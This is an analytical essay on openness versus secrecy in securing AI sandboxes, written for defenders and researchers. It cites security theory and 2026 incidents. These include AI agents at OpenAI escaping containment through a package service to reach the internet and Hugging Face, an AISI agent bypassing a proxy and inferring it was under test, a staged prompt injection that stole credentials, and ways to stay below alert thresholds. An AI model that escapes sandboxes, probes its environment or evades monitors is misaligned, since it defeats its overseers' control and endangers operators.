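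Evidence from real software supports the model only in part. Anderson cites Eric Rescorla's finding that the supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks very slowly, if at all, which fits the $K/t$ curve. A comparison of Windows and Linux fits less well. In the early 2000s, people reported about fifty vulnerabilities a year in each, though Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If users counted equally as testers, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson infers that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing, but reported flaws are a rough measure of reliability, so other explanations are possible.

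The model is most useful as a correction to the claims that openness is always safer or that secrecy always is. Anyone making either claim has to say which of the model's assumptions fails and why that failure favours their side.

### Swire on when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been President Clinton's chief privacy adviser, tried to reconcile the computer security maxim that "there is no security through obscurity" with the military maxim that "loose lips sink ships." He thought each could be right in different circumstances.

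*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) separates how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's page on the article summarises the four combinations and gives their names.

| | Disclosure helps attackers little | Disclosure helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Disclosure helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military and intelligence |

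According to the table, publishing is better in the open-source case and secrecy is better in the military one. The information-sharing case is harder to judge, because attackers can learn where to strike from the same warning that lets defenders protect themselves.

Most of the theory concerns how quickly attackers learn. Swire (2001), in an early draft titled *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well on the first trespasser, less well on the second, who may have seen the first fall in, and not at all once someone has posted its location on the internet. How well hiding works therefore depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt, and share what they learn.

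Software usually does badly on all three. Swire imagines a program with twelve possible ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. An attacker with a single copy would be foolish to try, but one who can make more copies can test each way in turn. Attempts also took little effort and were frequent even then, with the US military reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its computers each month.

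Dave Aitel, a security specialist, objected that even this example gave secrecy too much credit, because an attacker needs only one copy of a program and can run it as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true of a program running on someone else's system, because the attacker may not have continuous access to that system. His reply appears in Aitel's 2004 message to the Full Disclosure mailing list. Both points seem right, and they apply to different kinds of sandbox.

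Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because secrecy about monitoring can last much longer than secrecy about barriers. Someone who falls into a pit learns where it is, but a burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without discovering it.

Swire's theory is hard to apply precisely because it ranks each effect as high or low instead of assigning numbers. Shostack (2004) points this out in *Swire on Disclosure*, an otherwise admiring review. In a reply on Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack. A defender who underestimates this will keep relying on a hidden defense that attackers already know about.

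### A shared sandbox and a private one

Swire's theory implies that a sandbox's design should be public if thousands of organisations download it and run it on their own machines. Hiding the design does little good, because an attacker can install a copy, attack it for months without anyone noticing and share the results. Disclosure also helps the defenders a great deal, because there are too many of them to warn privately and nobody can order them all to install a fix.

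By Ross Anderson's theorem alone, an open sandbox would be as safe as a hidden one, because the people who run it and the people who attack it can inspect the same software. Which is safer then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain an advantage. A sandbox with many capable users is more likely to attract people who look for flaws and report them. But if many users are slow to install fixes, attackers can learn from each published fix about a weakness that some machines still have.

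A sandbox that one laboratory has built for its own research looks like Swire's military case. Outsiders can't get a copy. The defenders are a few employees who can discuss its design in private and whose managers can order a fix. Disclosure would help them mainly if outside experts volunteered to study a system that nobody else uses, which seems unlikely.

Anderson's model also gives the laboratory an advantage from secrecy, because its staff test with full knowledge and outsiders attack without it. But the advantage is limited. He cites an estimate that $\lambda$ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If $\lambda$ is 5, an outside attacker's chance on the next attempt is $K/5t$. For a public sandbox of the same original quality with 1,000 times as much effective testing, the attacker's chance would be $K/1{,}000t$, which is 200 times lower. In this model, the private sandbox is safer only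 if the public one has had less than five times as much effective testing.

A sandbox with a thousand times as many users doesn't get a thousand times as much effective testing, because most users run ordinary scripts like `analyse.py` and never look for a way out. A popular sandbox also attracts more attackers, and one flaw in it endangers every organisation that uses it. A private sandbox might also have a much lower $K$ because it does much less. These points reduce the popular sandbox's advantage, but a laboratory would need a good reason to think they eliminate it. Anthropic's experience is weak evidence for the same conclusion, since its custom proxy failed while gVisor held.

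The laboratory can get some of the benefits of both approaches by building on a public sandbox and keeping its own arrangement of machines and services private. Attackers then face heavily tested barriers and still have to figure out the layout.

The layout might stay secret for years from an outsider who sees nothing of the internal network, but an agent inside the sandbox can explore. OpenAI's research environment was private, yet agents there made repeated attempts, learned from them and left one another notes in the package service. Swire expects hidden traps to fail under these conditions, all of which held inside a single company. A laboratory that sandboxes agents is therefore less like Swire's military base than it first appears.

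### What the security experience implies for AI

Hall and colleagues ask what AI developers can learn from these decades of argument. They discuss openness about AI systems in general and explicitly set aside how to secure them, but some of their lessons also apply to sandboxes.

Developers should state what a system does not protect against, as well as what it does. *Sandlock*'s warning about flaws in the shared kernel is a good example, because users can see when to choose something else and outsiders have a clear claim to test.

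Security researchers have largely settled on telling the developer about a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. Hall and colleagues say AI is still at an earlier stage. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the research that would find flaws, and some developers have told researchers to remove parts of their findings. Companies treated security researchers in much the same way in the 1980s and 1990s, and sometimes threatened them with legal action.

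Hall and colleagues describe openness as a way of reasoning about what to disclose, to whom and with what consequences. They say it doesn't require disclosing every detail of a system, and they don't conclude that AI companies should publish everything. They object to relying on secrecy, which they think also tends to weaken designs indirectly.

Their evidence is mostly experience. They describe a broad consensus among security specialists, but say that much of it exists as folklore and institutional memory, with few written records. The consensus deserves weight because many of the people who hold it have spent their careers watching secret systems fail. However, the existing measurements, such as Schryen's and Ransbotham's, are less favourable to openness than the consensus is.

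The experience also applies better to the sandbox than to the AI model inside it. The sandbox is ordinary software, so the old arguments about inspection and repair apply with little adjustment. When a developer publishes its source code, a reader can find the missing check, point to the line and propose a correction. Publishing a model means releasing the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, which no one can read as a programmer reads code. Hall and colleagues note that researchers often have to study such models purely through their inputs and outputs. An outsider might show that a model sometimes leaks a key without being able to say which numbers are responsible or how to change them.

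## Does an AI attacker change the answer?

Most of the evidence about open and hidden mechanisms dates from when searching code for flaws took a skilled person's attention. The Heartbleed flaw was in public code for two years, and apparently nobody looked closely enough at the right line. AI models have made such searches much easier. Attackers can use the models to search public projects, and developers can use them to search their own code first. Both may also be able to search programs whose source code isn't public.

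### Cheap searches of public code

Open-source software used to get some accidental protection from its size. Anyone could read a sandbox's code, but few attackers had the skill and patience to search hundreds of thousands of lines for one missing check. If a model can do this for a few dollars, that protection disappears, and a project whose developers haven't run the same search is worse off than before.

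Part of this work has become cheap, as Heelan describes in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. His agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, found a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small open-source program that runs JavaScript. He then had agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write exploits for the flaw against various protections. They produced more than 40 exploits across six scenarios and solved most of the challenges in less than an hour. An Opus 4.5 run that used its full budget of 30 million tokens cost about $30.

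In the hardest scenario, Heelan had removed QuickJS's functions for using files, and a seccomp filter stopped QuickJS from starting a shell. GPT-5.2 still wrote a file to the disk after just over three hours. That run cost about $50, or nearly $150 counting the others Heelan ran in parallel.

QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so these prices may not apply to larger targets. The agents also used known gaps in the protections, as human attackers do, rather than finding a new general way to defeat them. The experiment supports the claim that attackers can cheaply turn a flaw in public code into a working attack. But the agents read the source code, and Heelan didn't test them without it, so we can't tell how much it helped.

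A model may also have read a sandbox's manual and code during training, and would then start with knowledge that an attacker once had to acquire. This matters most for an agent with no internet access, because any other agent could look the manual up. But a manual reveals much less than the hints that sped up models in SandboxEscapeBench, so training on documentation probably helps an attacker only a little, though nobody has measured the effect.

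### The patch gap

When developers publish a fix, they also reveal the flaw. Anyone can compare the old and new code and see, for example, that only the new version checks the length of a message. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given machine. During that time, an attacker can use the fix to work out how to attack machines that don't have it yet.

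*Illustration with invented dates*

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developers publish a fix |
| 1 | An attacker has a working exploit based on the fix |
| 21 | The user installs the fix |

The patch gap here is 21 days, and the user is exposed for 20 of them. If the attacker had needed two weeks to write the exploit, the user would have been exposed for only 7 days. Faster attackers can therefore nearly triple the exposure of a user who installs fixes exactly as promptly as before. Installing the fix on day 2 would cut the exposure to one day. (The illustration assumes that no attacker knew about the flaw before day 0.)

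An exploit on day 1 is plausible for a small program, given the speed of Heelan's agents. But they started with a flaw he had already identified. An attacker starting from a large software update must first find which of its changes fixed a security flaw, and Heelan's experiment doesn't show how long that takes.

OpenAI's agents exploited a patch gap on 19 July. They retrieved an exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in the kernel beneath their container and adapted it to the machine. In the Trail of Bits test, the agent also used flaws whose fixes hadn't reached the researcher's version of Linux. The July case provides little evidence of how quickly AI can turn a fix into an attack, because the agents started with an existing exploit and it's unclear who wrote it.

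A published fix may now also endanger other projects. OpenAI describes a system, built for a joint project with Trail of Bits, that extracts patterns from records of past flaws and searches other programs for similar mistakes. Other models discard weak results before engineers check the rest. The system is meant for defenders, but an attacker could build a similar one. A fix published for one sandbox could then lead the attacker to a similar flaw in another that hasn't been fixed.

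This makes the patch gap the best argument that openness has become riskier. But it is mainly an argument for installing fixes faster, because closed software has a patch gap too. Attackers can compare two compiled versions of a program. This is harder than comparing source code, but specialists have long done it routinely.

The gap also depends on who installs the fix. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) announced fixes for Artifactory, the package service OpenAI's agents had escaped through. JFrog had already protected customers whose copies it hosts, but customers who ran Artifactory themselves still had to upgrade. Similarly, a company that runs a sandbox on its own servers can sometimes install a fix before publishing it, but when a sandbox runs on thousands of laptops, some users will always update late.

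JFrog concludes that the speed of fixing flaws is now the most important factor in security. It points out that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But fast fixes help only against reported flaws, and soon afterwards the agents used another flaw to escape through the rebuilt service.

### Searching software without its source

Hiding the source code protects a program only to the extent that attackers need it. In Ross Anderson's model, a company that tests with the source but hides it from attackers makes each of their attempts $\lambda$ times less likely to find a flaw, with $\lambda$ perhaps as high as 5. If AI could search compiled programs almost as well as source code, $\lambda$ might fall to 1.25. Secrecy would then give very little protection, because an attempt without the source would be four-fifths as likely to find a flaw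 as an attempt with it.

But $\lambda$ could also rise, if models benefit more from source code than people do. Testing this directly would require giving the same model the same programs with and without their source code, and the evidence from 2026 is less direct.

Heelan is almost certain that an agent built on Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could produce working exploits from the compiled software of many routers and cameras in less than a week. He offers this expert prediction as an example of what AI companies and institutes should test.

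Patch the Planet, a joint project of OpenAI and Trail of Bits, covers more than 30 open-source projects. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes the work on zlib, a widely used compression library. The engineers told the model what class of dangerous bugs to look for, but not how to find them. The model decided that reading the source would waste tokens because so many people had already reviewed zlib. It used fuzzing instead, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for failures.

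The model wrote tests for a dozen of the library's entry points in a day. Trail of Bits estimates that the same work would take a skilled researcher weeks. The tests found several flaws, which Trail of Bits will describe once the developers have fixed them. Until then, nobody else can judge how serious the flaws are, and both companies have an interest in a good result.

The model used zlib's source code to compile special versions that reveal memory errors and turn on rarely used features, so the zlib work doesn't show that models can do without source code. An attacker with only a compiled copy could still fuzz it, but with more difficulty. The work is better evidence that years of public review had made the library harder to attack by reading its code, and that a good model can still find flaws this review missed.

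The clearest numbers for closed software concern Artifactory. According to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026), JFrog fixed nine flaws in it on 27 July, and the official records credit OpenAI researchers with eight of them. OpenAI's incident report describes another flaw that isn't among the nine. The records credit people, but Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model was the first to discover and exploit a flaw in the service.

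Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concludes that the best models, without guardrails, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". This goes further than the evidence. The agent in the Trail of Bits test didn't escape from Firecracker, even though it would be surprising if Firecracker had no exploitable flaw. Still, eight flaws in one widely used product make it hard to argue that unpublished code is safe from AI.

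### Was OpenAI's package service closed-source?

GitLab draws a stronger conclusion from the incident. It says, without giving a source for either claim, that the package service was closed-source and that its code was never in the agent's training data. If both are true, OpenAI's agents found serious flaws in a program they had never seen.

Artifactory comes in several editions, and JFrog still offers one for Java packages that it calls a "free, open source version". OpenAI's report doesn't seem to say which edition the company used, but the features it mentions suggest it wasn't a free one. The agents installed plugins and attacked the parts of the service that handle Ruby packages and container images. JFrog's *Feature Comparison Matrix* shows that no free edition supports plugins, and that the open-source one handles neither Ruby packages nor container images. Plugins also work only on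 copies that customers run themselves, according to JFrog's *Manage User Plugins*, and JFrog confirms that OpenAI ran its own copy.

OpenAI therefore almost certainly used a paid edition, and GitLab is probably right to call it closed-source. The statement about training data is much less well supported, and GitLab doesn't explain how it would know what OpenAI trained on. According to JFrog's account of its history, Artifactory began as an open-source tool that outside developers helped to improve, and the company formed around it in 2008. A model's training data could easily include that older code and anything the paid edition shares with the current open-source one. JFrog's manuals are also public.

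The agents may also have been able to read the program once they had broken into it. At first they could only send requests to the service and study the replies. From 26 June they had administrator access and could install plugins, which run inside Artifactory. JFrog's *Write Plugins* says that plugins can use all of the compiled Java classes that make up Artifactory. Standard tools can turn compiled Java back into fairly readable code, but it is unclear whether the agents did this.

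They found the flaws that gave them internet and administrator access before they could install a plugin, so if they inspected the program from inside, that could have helped them only with the flaws they found later.

Two published numbers give opposite impressions of how hard the attack was, and neither measures how much extra work the hidden code caused. GitLab says that the agents compromised the service within roughly the first half hour of the test. That leaves out weeks of earlier work, in which agents shared what they learned. They made their first recorded attempt on 8 May and took 18 days to reach the internet. JFrog says that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours, which would suggest that attacking the hidden code took a huge amount of computing. But according to benarent, a blogger who took notes at OpenAI's Black Hat talk, that figure describes the later investigation,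 in which OpenAI's tools went through more than 7 billion agent runs.

The incident refutes the claim that closed source will keep capable agents out. But it doesn't show that hiding the code gave no protection, because nobody tested the same agents against a similar open-source service. They might have needed hours there instead of 18 days, or they might have found no flaw because outsiders had already reported it and it had been fixed.

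Another part of the incident suggests that source code does help attackers. According to Benarent's notes, the agents found a way to read files on one of Hugging Face's servers, copied source code from it, and used it to work out where to look next. But an attacker who finds one flaw in a system may be able to read the rest of its code even if that code is secret.

### What an agent learned inside a sandbox

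A company that publishes nothing about a sandbox can still reveal a lot to the programs inside it. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment the institute ran on one of its own sandboxes. The researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in the sandbox and asked it to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all outside connections except those to language models, which went through internal proxies.

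The agent identified AISI from names in the network settings and in certificates, which are files servers use to prove their identity. It worked out an employee's full name from a username in another setting. It also identified the cloud provider and the hardware, and reconstructed how the sandbox routed and authenticated requests to language models. One request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had adapted for its research, and the agent used them to build an accurate timeline of the institute's projects.

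The researchers tried to remove the clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. For example, they added a proxy to hide AISI's internal addresses. The agent bypassed it, connected directly to outside services and found AISI's name in their certificates.

This is strong evidence against relying on a secret layout when an agent is inside the sandbox. A script like `analyse.py` could copy the same settings, but a person would have to study them and write a new script for the next attempt, while an agent can do both in minutes.

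The experiment involved one agent on one platform, and the agent was told to investigate. An agent doing ordinary work would probably look around less. AISI also doesn't describe an escape. The employee's name doesn't give access to anything by itself, although knowing how requests are authenticated could help an attacker work out where to look for a flaw.

The agent also used what it already knew about AISI's work to infer that it was in a test. That gives some support to the worry about training on public documents, but the harm is a misleading test result rather than an escape, since a model that knows it is in a test may behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. Testers therefore have a good reason to hide some details, even if the sandbox is secure. AISI warns that removing every clue may not work, because an unnaturally empty environment also suggests a test.

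### Running the same models first

Developers can have a model search their code for flaws before they release it, when attackers don't yet have a copy. AISI tried something similar by having several leading models attack a test copy of its platform with the same defences as the live one. Every model found something worth fixing, so developers don't need the very best model to benefit. AISI thinks larger token budgets might reveal more. A platform where every model finds a flaw probably also has flaws that none of them found.

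Anderson's model gives a rough idea of what happens when both sides use AI. If AI lets both do ten times as much testing, each of the attacker's attempts is a tenth as likely to find a flaw, but the attacker makes ten times as many, so the attacker can expect to find the same number of flaws per day.

This balance depends on developers doing the extra testing and fixing what they find. Google can use models to test gVisor, and AWS can do the same for Firecracker. A small project with a few volunteers may not have the money for this, but attackers can still search its code. For neglected open-source projects, AI has probably made openness more dangerous. Patch the Planet tries to correct this, but it covers only 30 projects, a tiny fraction of the open-source software in use.

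Findings also need to be checked. Trail of Bits expects models to flood already overstretched maintainers with bug reports. GPT-5.5-Cyber helped by discarding weak findings, including a real crash in zlib that almost no program would trigger. Trail of Bits warns that without strict rules about what counts as a finding, an agent will confidently report many false ones.

According to benarent's notes, OpenAI's speakers at Black Hat advised defenders to apply more model effort to their own systems than an adversary would. They also advised automating the writing and installation of fixes, because automating only the search for flaws leaves engineers with a longer list to fix. They said the July incident had demonstrated a fully automated attack, but nobody had yet demonstrated a fully automated defence. OpenAI sells models that could do this work, but this last observation is more credible because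 it counts against the company's own optimism about defence.

For now, attackers therefore have an advantage after a flaw becomes known. Closing the source would do little to change that, because it wouldn't speed up the fix.

### Cal.com closes its source

At least one company has closed its code because of AI. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, had been open source for five years when its co-founder Pumfleet announced in April 2026 that it was making its main product private. His post, *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, gave security as the only reason. A day later he wrote on LinkedIn that "Open source is dead", as FOSS Force reported. Claw Times cites press coverage that calls Cal.com the first major commercial open-source project to name AI as its reason for closing.

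Pumfleet argues that finding a flaw used to take an expert a lot of time, but that AI can now scan public code systematically. He compares open source to giving attackers the blueprints of a vault. Cal.com had tried new AI security products, but each one reported different flaws, so the company couldn't tell what was secure. Pumfleet calls closing the source an imperfect solution and hopes to open it again one day.

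The company released a version of the code for hobbyists, called Cal.diy, which anyone can read. Pumfleet says the private version has diverged a lot from it, with major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and data. That limits what an attacker can learn from the public version, but they can still read any code the two share.

Avery Pennarun of the networking company Tailscale, who blogs as apenwarr, discussed open source and AI with Cal.com's chief executive at a conference in May. His introduction to the transcript, apenwarr (2026), in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, is more hopeful. He says AI, which was built on open source, is now helping it by finding bugs and writing fixes faster than people can review them. He expects reviewing to become the bottleneck and suggests using AI for that too. This is reasonable for a company with engineers to supervise the work, but an AI reviewer can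 miss the same flaws as an AI author.

Pumfleet's own evidence also supports a different conclusion. If every scanner finds different flaws, the software probably has many, and hiding the code doesn't remove any of them. He mentions a 27-year-old flaw that AI found in the kernel of BSD, a family of open-source operating systems. Human reviewers had missed it all that time, but once AI found it, developers could fix it. He gives no figures for attacks on Cal.com or for how many flaws the scanners found in its code.

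His decision may still make sense for Cal.com. Its customers use a service on the company's servers, so attackers can't easily get a copy of the private code and have to find flaws by sending requests, which probably slows them down. But Cal.com also loses any reports from outsiders who would have used the same models to find flaws in that code.

A sandbox that customers install on their own machines would gain less from closing its source, because attackers could still have a model search a compiled copy for vulnerabilities.

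## What should be published, and what kept secret?

Cal.com made one decision for its whole product, but the parts of a containment system need different decisions. Publishing an access token helps only attackers, while publishing a sandbox's default settings mainly helps the people who depend on it. The table sorts the parts by who would gain from disclosure and how quickly the defender could replace a part that leaked. The replacement times are rough estimates for a company with competent staff.

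| Part | Who gains from disclosure? | How quickly can the defender replace it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Users and reviewers, and attackers to some extent | Months | Publish the design, but not a map of the machines |
| Source code | Users, if capable people read it, and attackers | Days for one fix, much longer for a redesign | Publish it if customers install the software; otherwise it depends on who would review it |
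| Configuration | Users and maintainers, and attackers if it has gaps | Minutes to days | Publish the defaults and the reasons for them; keep details of one site private |
| Credentials | Attackers | Seconds to hours, once somebody notices the leak | Keep them secret and change them after a leak |
| Random values | Attackers | At the next restart | Publish the method and keep the values secret |
| Decoy files and canary tokens | Attackers, who can avoid them | Minutes | Keep their locations secret |
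| Alert thresholds | Attackers, who can stay below them | Minutes, though choosing good ones takes longer | Keep them secret, but show them to an auditor |
| Private test sets | Other researchers, and developers who want a better score | Weeks or months | Publish the method and some examples |
| Unpatched flaws | Attackers immediately, and users who can protect themselves | When users install a fix | Tell the maintainer first and publish later |

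Configuration is easy to change but rarely has to be secret. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains how an open-source project confines its agents and which accidents it wants to prevent, such as an agent opening a file of stored logins to save the user a step, or obeying a request for cloud credentials hidden in an incoming report. It explains this so that someone who later adds a permitted site doesn't undo the protection another layer provides. Attackers can read the explanation too, but the project's maintainers probably gain more from it.

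An alert threshold is the level of suspicious activity that triggers an alarm. If a monitor raises an alarm at 100 blocked connections per minute, an attacker who knows this can stay at 99. Trying all 16.6 million combinations of address and port on the small company network described earlier would then take about 117 days, compared with less than half an hour at full speed. The threshold therefore still slows the attacker after it leaks. A defender who set the threshold at 100,000 and relied on keeping it secret would have much less protection after a leak.

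Disclosing a private test set makes its results unreliable, though it doesn't weaken the sandbox. Developers can tune a defence to tests they have seen, and a model may have been trained on the answers. The SandboxEscapeBench team keeps some of its tests private. Researchers have a better reason to hide a test set than a setting they could change in a minute, because replacing a leaked set takes specialists weeks.

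### Decoys and random values

A canary token is a credential, file or piece of text that has no legitimate use, so any use of it signals a problem. In the running example, the company could put a fake SSH key where `analyse.py` would expect a real one. The key works only on a server that raises an alarm. If the script uploads the key and the attacker tries to log in with it, the company learns that the script was malicious.

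After the staged attack in which an employee ran a prompt that stole cloud credentials, Anthropic's researchers shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack and might follow the prompt. The researchers then added a canary string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent read the prompt, though the string couldn't stop the agent from following it.

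Secrecy helps when a real key is stored among decoys. If a folder contains one real key and three decoys, an intruder who picks a key at random triggers the alarm three times out of four, while an intruder who knows which key is real never triggers it. But the company would do better to keep the real key out of the sandbox and leave only decoys. If an intruder then learned that the keys were decoys, the company would lose an alarm, but the intruder would still have no real key.

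Decoy credentials are harder to use with agents, because a well-meaning agent may open dozens of files while looking for a setting. If opening the decoy triggers an alarm, the alarm could go off constantly. An attempt to log in with the decoy is much better evidence of a problem, and an alarm on logins would also catch a well-meaning agent that tries credentials nobody gave it.

A defender can calculate how hard a random secret is to guess. On ordinary 64-bit PCs, Linux can place the kernel's code at about 512 positions in memory, so a single blind guess is right about 0.2% of the time. A wrong guess usually crashes the machine, which gives the defender a chance to notice. A 128-bit session token has too many possible values for guessing to be practical. A defender can therefore rely on the token's secrecy by itself, but should treat the kernel's position only as an obstacle.

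### When does secrecy help as an extra layer?

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an enforced control fails in 10% of attempts by attackers who know how it works, and that hiding the design halves that rate. Attackers then succeed in 5% of attempts until the design becomes known, and in 10% afterwards. The defender can't choose when the design becomes known and may not notice when it does, so the control has to be acceptable at a 10% failure rate.

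Repeated attempts reduce the benefit of secrecy. An agent can make 20 attempts in an afternoon. If the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once against the hidden design, compared with 88% against the known one.

Secrecy is worth more when somebody is watching. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $q$ the chance that the defender notices a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker gets in before the defender reacts is

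$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

If the defender notices 30% of failed attempts, this comes to 27% for the known design and 15% for the hidden one, so secrecy prevents almost half of the eventual break-ins. But if nobody responds to the alarms, $q$ is zero and the formula gives 100% for both designs, because a persistent attacker eventually gets in. Saltzer and Schroeder recorded in a footnote the military argument that secrecy makes a break-in more likely to be detected. These results support that argument, but only for organisations that act on what they detect.

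Secrecy does harm if it prevents a review that would have found a fault. Suppose publishing the design would attract a reviewer who finds one, and fixing it would cut the failure rate from 10% to 2%. The failure rate would then be 2% with publication and at least 5% with secrecy.

The reviewer may never turn up, though. If the chance of a review is $r$, the expected failure rate after publication is $10 - 8r$ percent. If the secret would never leak, publishing is better only when $r$ is above 62.5%. If the secret leaks halfway through the product's life, the hidden design's failure rate averages 7.5%, and publishing is better when $r$ is above about 31%. A chance that high seems plausible for a sandbox that thousands of companies use, and much less so for one that a single laboratory built for itself.

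A company could also get the benefits of both review and secrecy by paying for a confidential review. In the example, the reviewer's fix would cut the failure rate to 2%, and hiding the design might halve that to 1%, but the control would still have to be acceptable at 2%.

### Audits and coordinated disclosure

Customers can't see a confidential review, so they need some reason to believe the result. A statement that "experts reviewed the sandbox" gives them very little reason to. A useful audit report lists the version the auditors examined, what they attacked, how long they had and which faults the company fixed.

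Who publishes the findings also matters. After the July incident, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood published their own report. An outside group that publishes under its own name can contradict the company, whereas a paid adviser's doubts may never reach the public. But the company still decides which records the outside group can see.

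People who find individual flaws usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, telling the developer first and publishing later. Many companies now have a team that handles such reports, and some pay people who submit them.

Hall and colleagues point out that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, and that a particular attack is only evidence of it. People easily forget this when a report embarrasses them. Suppressing the report leaves the flaw for the next person to find and stops other developers from learning to avoid the same mistake.

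OpenAI reported the first serious flaw in its package service to JFrog on 6 July. Keeping the flaw private temporarily protected JFrog's other customers from people who might have copied the attack. It didn't protect against flaws that neither company knew about, and OpenAI's agents were using another one two days later. Coordinated disclosure also leaves a public record of what went wrong and how quickly the developer responded. Customers can check that record without seeing source code, and the speed of the fixes is probably a better guide than the number of flaws.

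### Remote attestation

A customer of a hosted sandbox may also want to know whether the operator is running the software that the auditors examined. Remote attestation can help. When the machine starts, a security chip or the processor itself computes a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that would change if even one line of the sandbox's code changed. The chip or processor then signs the list of hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

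A hash doesn't show that software is safe, so someone the customer trusts has to examine the software and confirm that it produces that hash. An auditor can do this under a confidentiality agreement. The customer can then connect the audit to the running machine, and the company doesn't have to publish any code. Before uploading the sales figures, the user in the running example could have a program check that the remote machine is running the audited version.

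The check usually covers what the machine loaded at startup, so it may not reveal that an attacker has since taken over a program. It also has to cover the configuration, because otherwise a sound proxy would pass even if its allowlist permitted everything. The customer also has to trust the hardware. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel processors more than once, and anyone with such a key can sign a false list.

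### What seL4's proof covers

Testing and auditing can find flaws but can't show that none remain. A formal proof can rule out certain kinds of flaw. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel cut down to a few basic jobs such as managing memory and passing messages between programs. It had about 8,700 lines of C when researchers in Australia finished the first proof in 2009.

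They wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do in response to every request. They then proved, with a computer program checking each step, that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. This rules out whole classes of mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The work uncovered 144 faults that earlier testing had missed. Later proofs showed that a program can't read or change another program's data without permission and, for some processors, that the compiled code matches the C.

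The proof rests on assumptions:

- The hardware works as its documentation describes.
- Some start-up code and hand-written machine code is correct.
- Hardware devices can't write to memory that the kernel is protecting.
- Whoever set up the system gave each program the right permissions.

It doesn't cover information that leaks through timing, so Lampson's covert channels remain possible. It also applies only to particular processors and settings, and most of it assumes the kernel runs on a single core.

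For `analyse.py`, the proof would help only indirectly. Python needs the services of a full operating system, which seL4 doesn't provide, so the script would run in a Linux virtual machine with seL4 as the hypervisor. seL4 would keep that machine separate from everything else, but the proof wouldn't cover the software that imitates the virtual machine's disk and network card. If someone had shared a folder containing the SSH key with the virtual machine, the script could read the key and the proof would still hold.

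Newer projects have applied the method to software that cloud companies already use. In 2021, researchers at Columbia University presented SeKVM, a version of Linux's KVM. They moved the code that protects each virtual machine's data into a core of about 3,800 lines, and proved that the core protects the data even if an attacker controls the rest of the host's kernel. In December 2025, AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a formally verified component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on its newest servers. Both projects made the critical part small enough to verify, as Anderson wanted in 1972.

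A company could keep its code and proof secret, publish only the specification and the assumptions, and let an auditor run the proof checker. seL4's developers published both the code and the proofs, which seems sensible. An attacker who reads them learns that attacking the C code is probably a waste of time and that the hardware or the configuration is a better target, but the attacker could have guessed that without reading them.

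### Anthropic's published runtime

Anthropic has released the source code of the sandbox runtime it developed for Claude Code, and says it did so that people can audit the sandbox's boundary. The runtime can also confine other programs, such as add-on tool servers.

An outsider, the GitHub user bendrucker, has already reported a serious fault in it. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the runtime failed to enforce its network limits properly if the user hadn't listed any permitted sites. Someone who ran `analyse.py` with an empty list, expecting it to have no network access, might have left it free to upload the SSH key. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

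This is the kind of review that supporters of openness hope for, and the fault was serious enough to justify the effort. It's less clear that finding it required the source code. A user of a closed program could have found the same fault by trying a connection that should have failed, and Anthropic could have found it that way in its own tests.

Publication also lets people reuse the design. PyPI's *Sandbox Runtime (Python)*, a page in the public registry of Python packages, describes a Python version that mirrors Anthropic's original. The Python version keeps the "research preview" label and the stated aim of helping others build safer agents. Such copies spread a good design, but they can also spread its faults, and their users depend on another maintainer to carry over each fix.

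Willison (2026), an independent developer who often writes about AI security, called Anthropic's account of its designs and mistakes "fantastic" and said it had reminded him to take another look at the runtime. His interest isn't an audit, but outside review can't happen unless someone chooses to look.

### OpenAI's incident report

OpenAI said it published its technical report on the July incident to share lessons that could help the rest of the industry with containment, monitoring and response.

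The report discloses an unusual amount about how the environment worked, including the package service and the login that many workloads shared. Other companies can compare their own systems with that description. An attacker gains less from it, because OpenAI has since rebuilt much of the environment.

The report describes attacks on Hugging Face's servers in considerable technical detail. This could help attackers more than the rest of the report, because other services may have similar unfixed flaws. Defenders of those services also need some of that detail. The usual compromise is to fix the known cases first, then describe the type of flaw fully enough that others can search for it.

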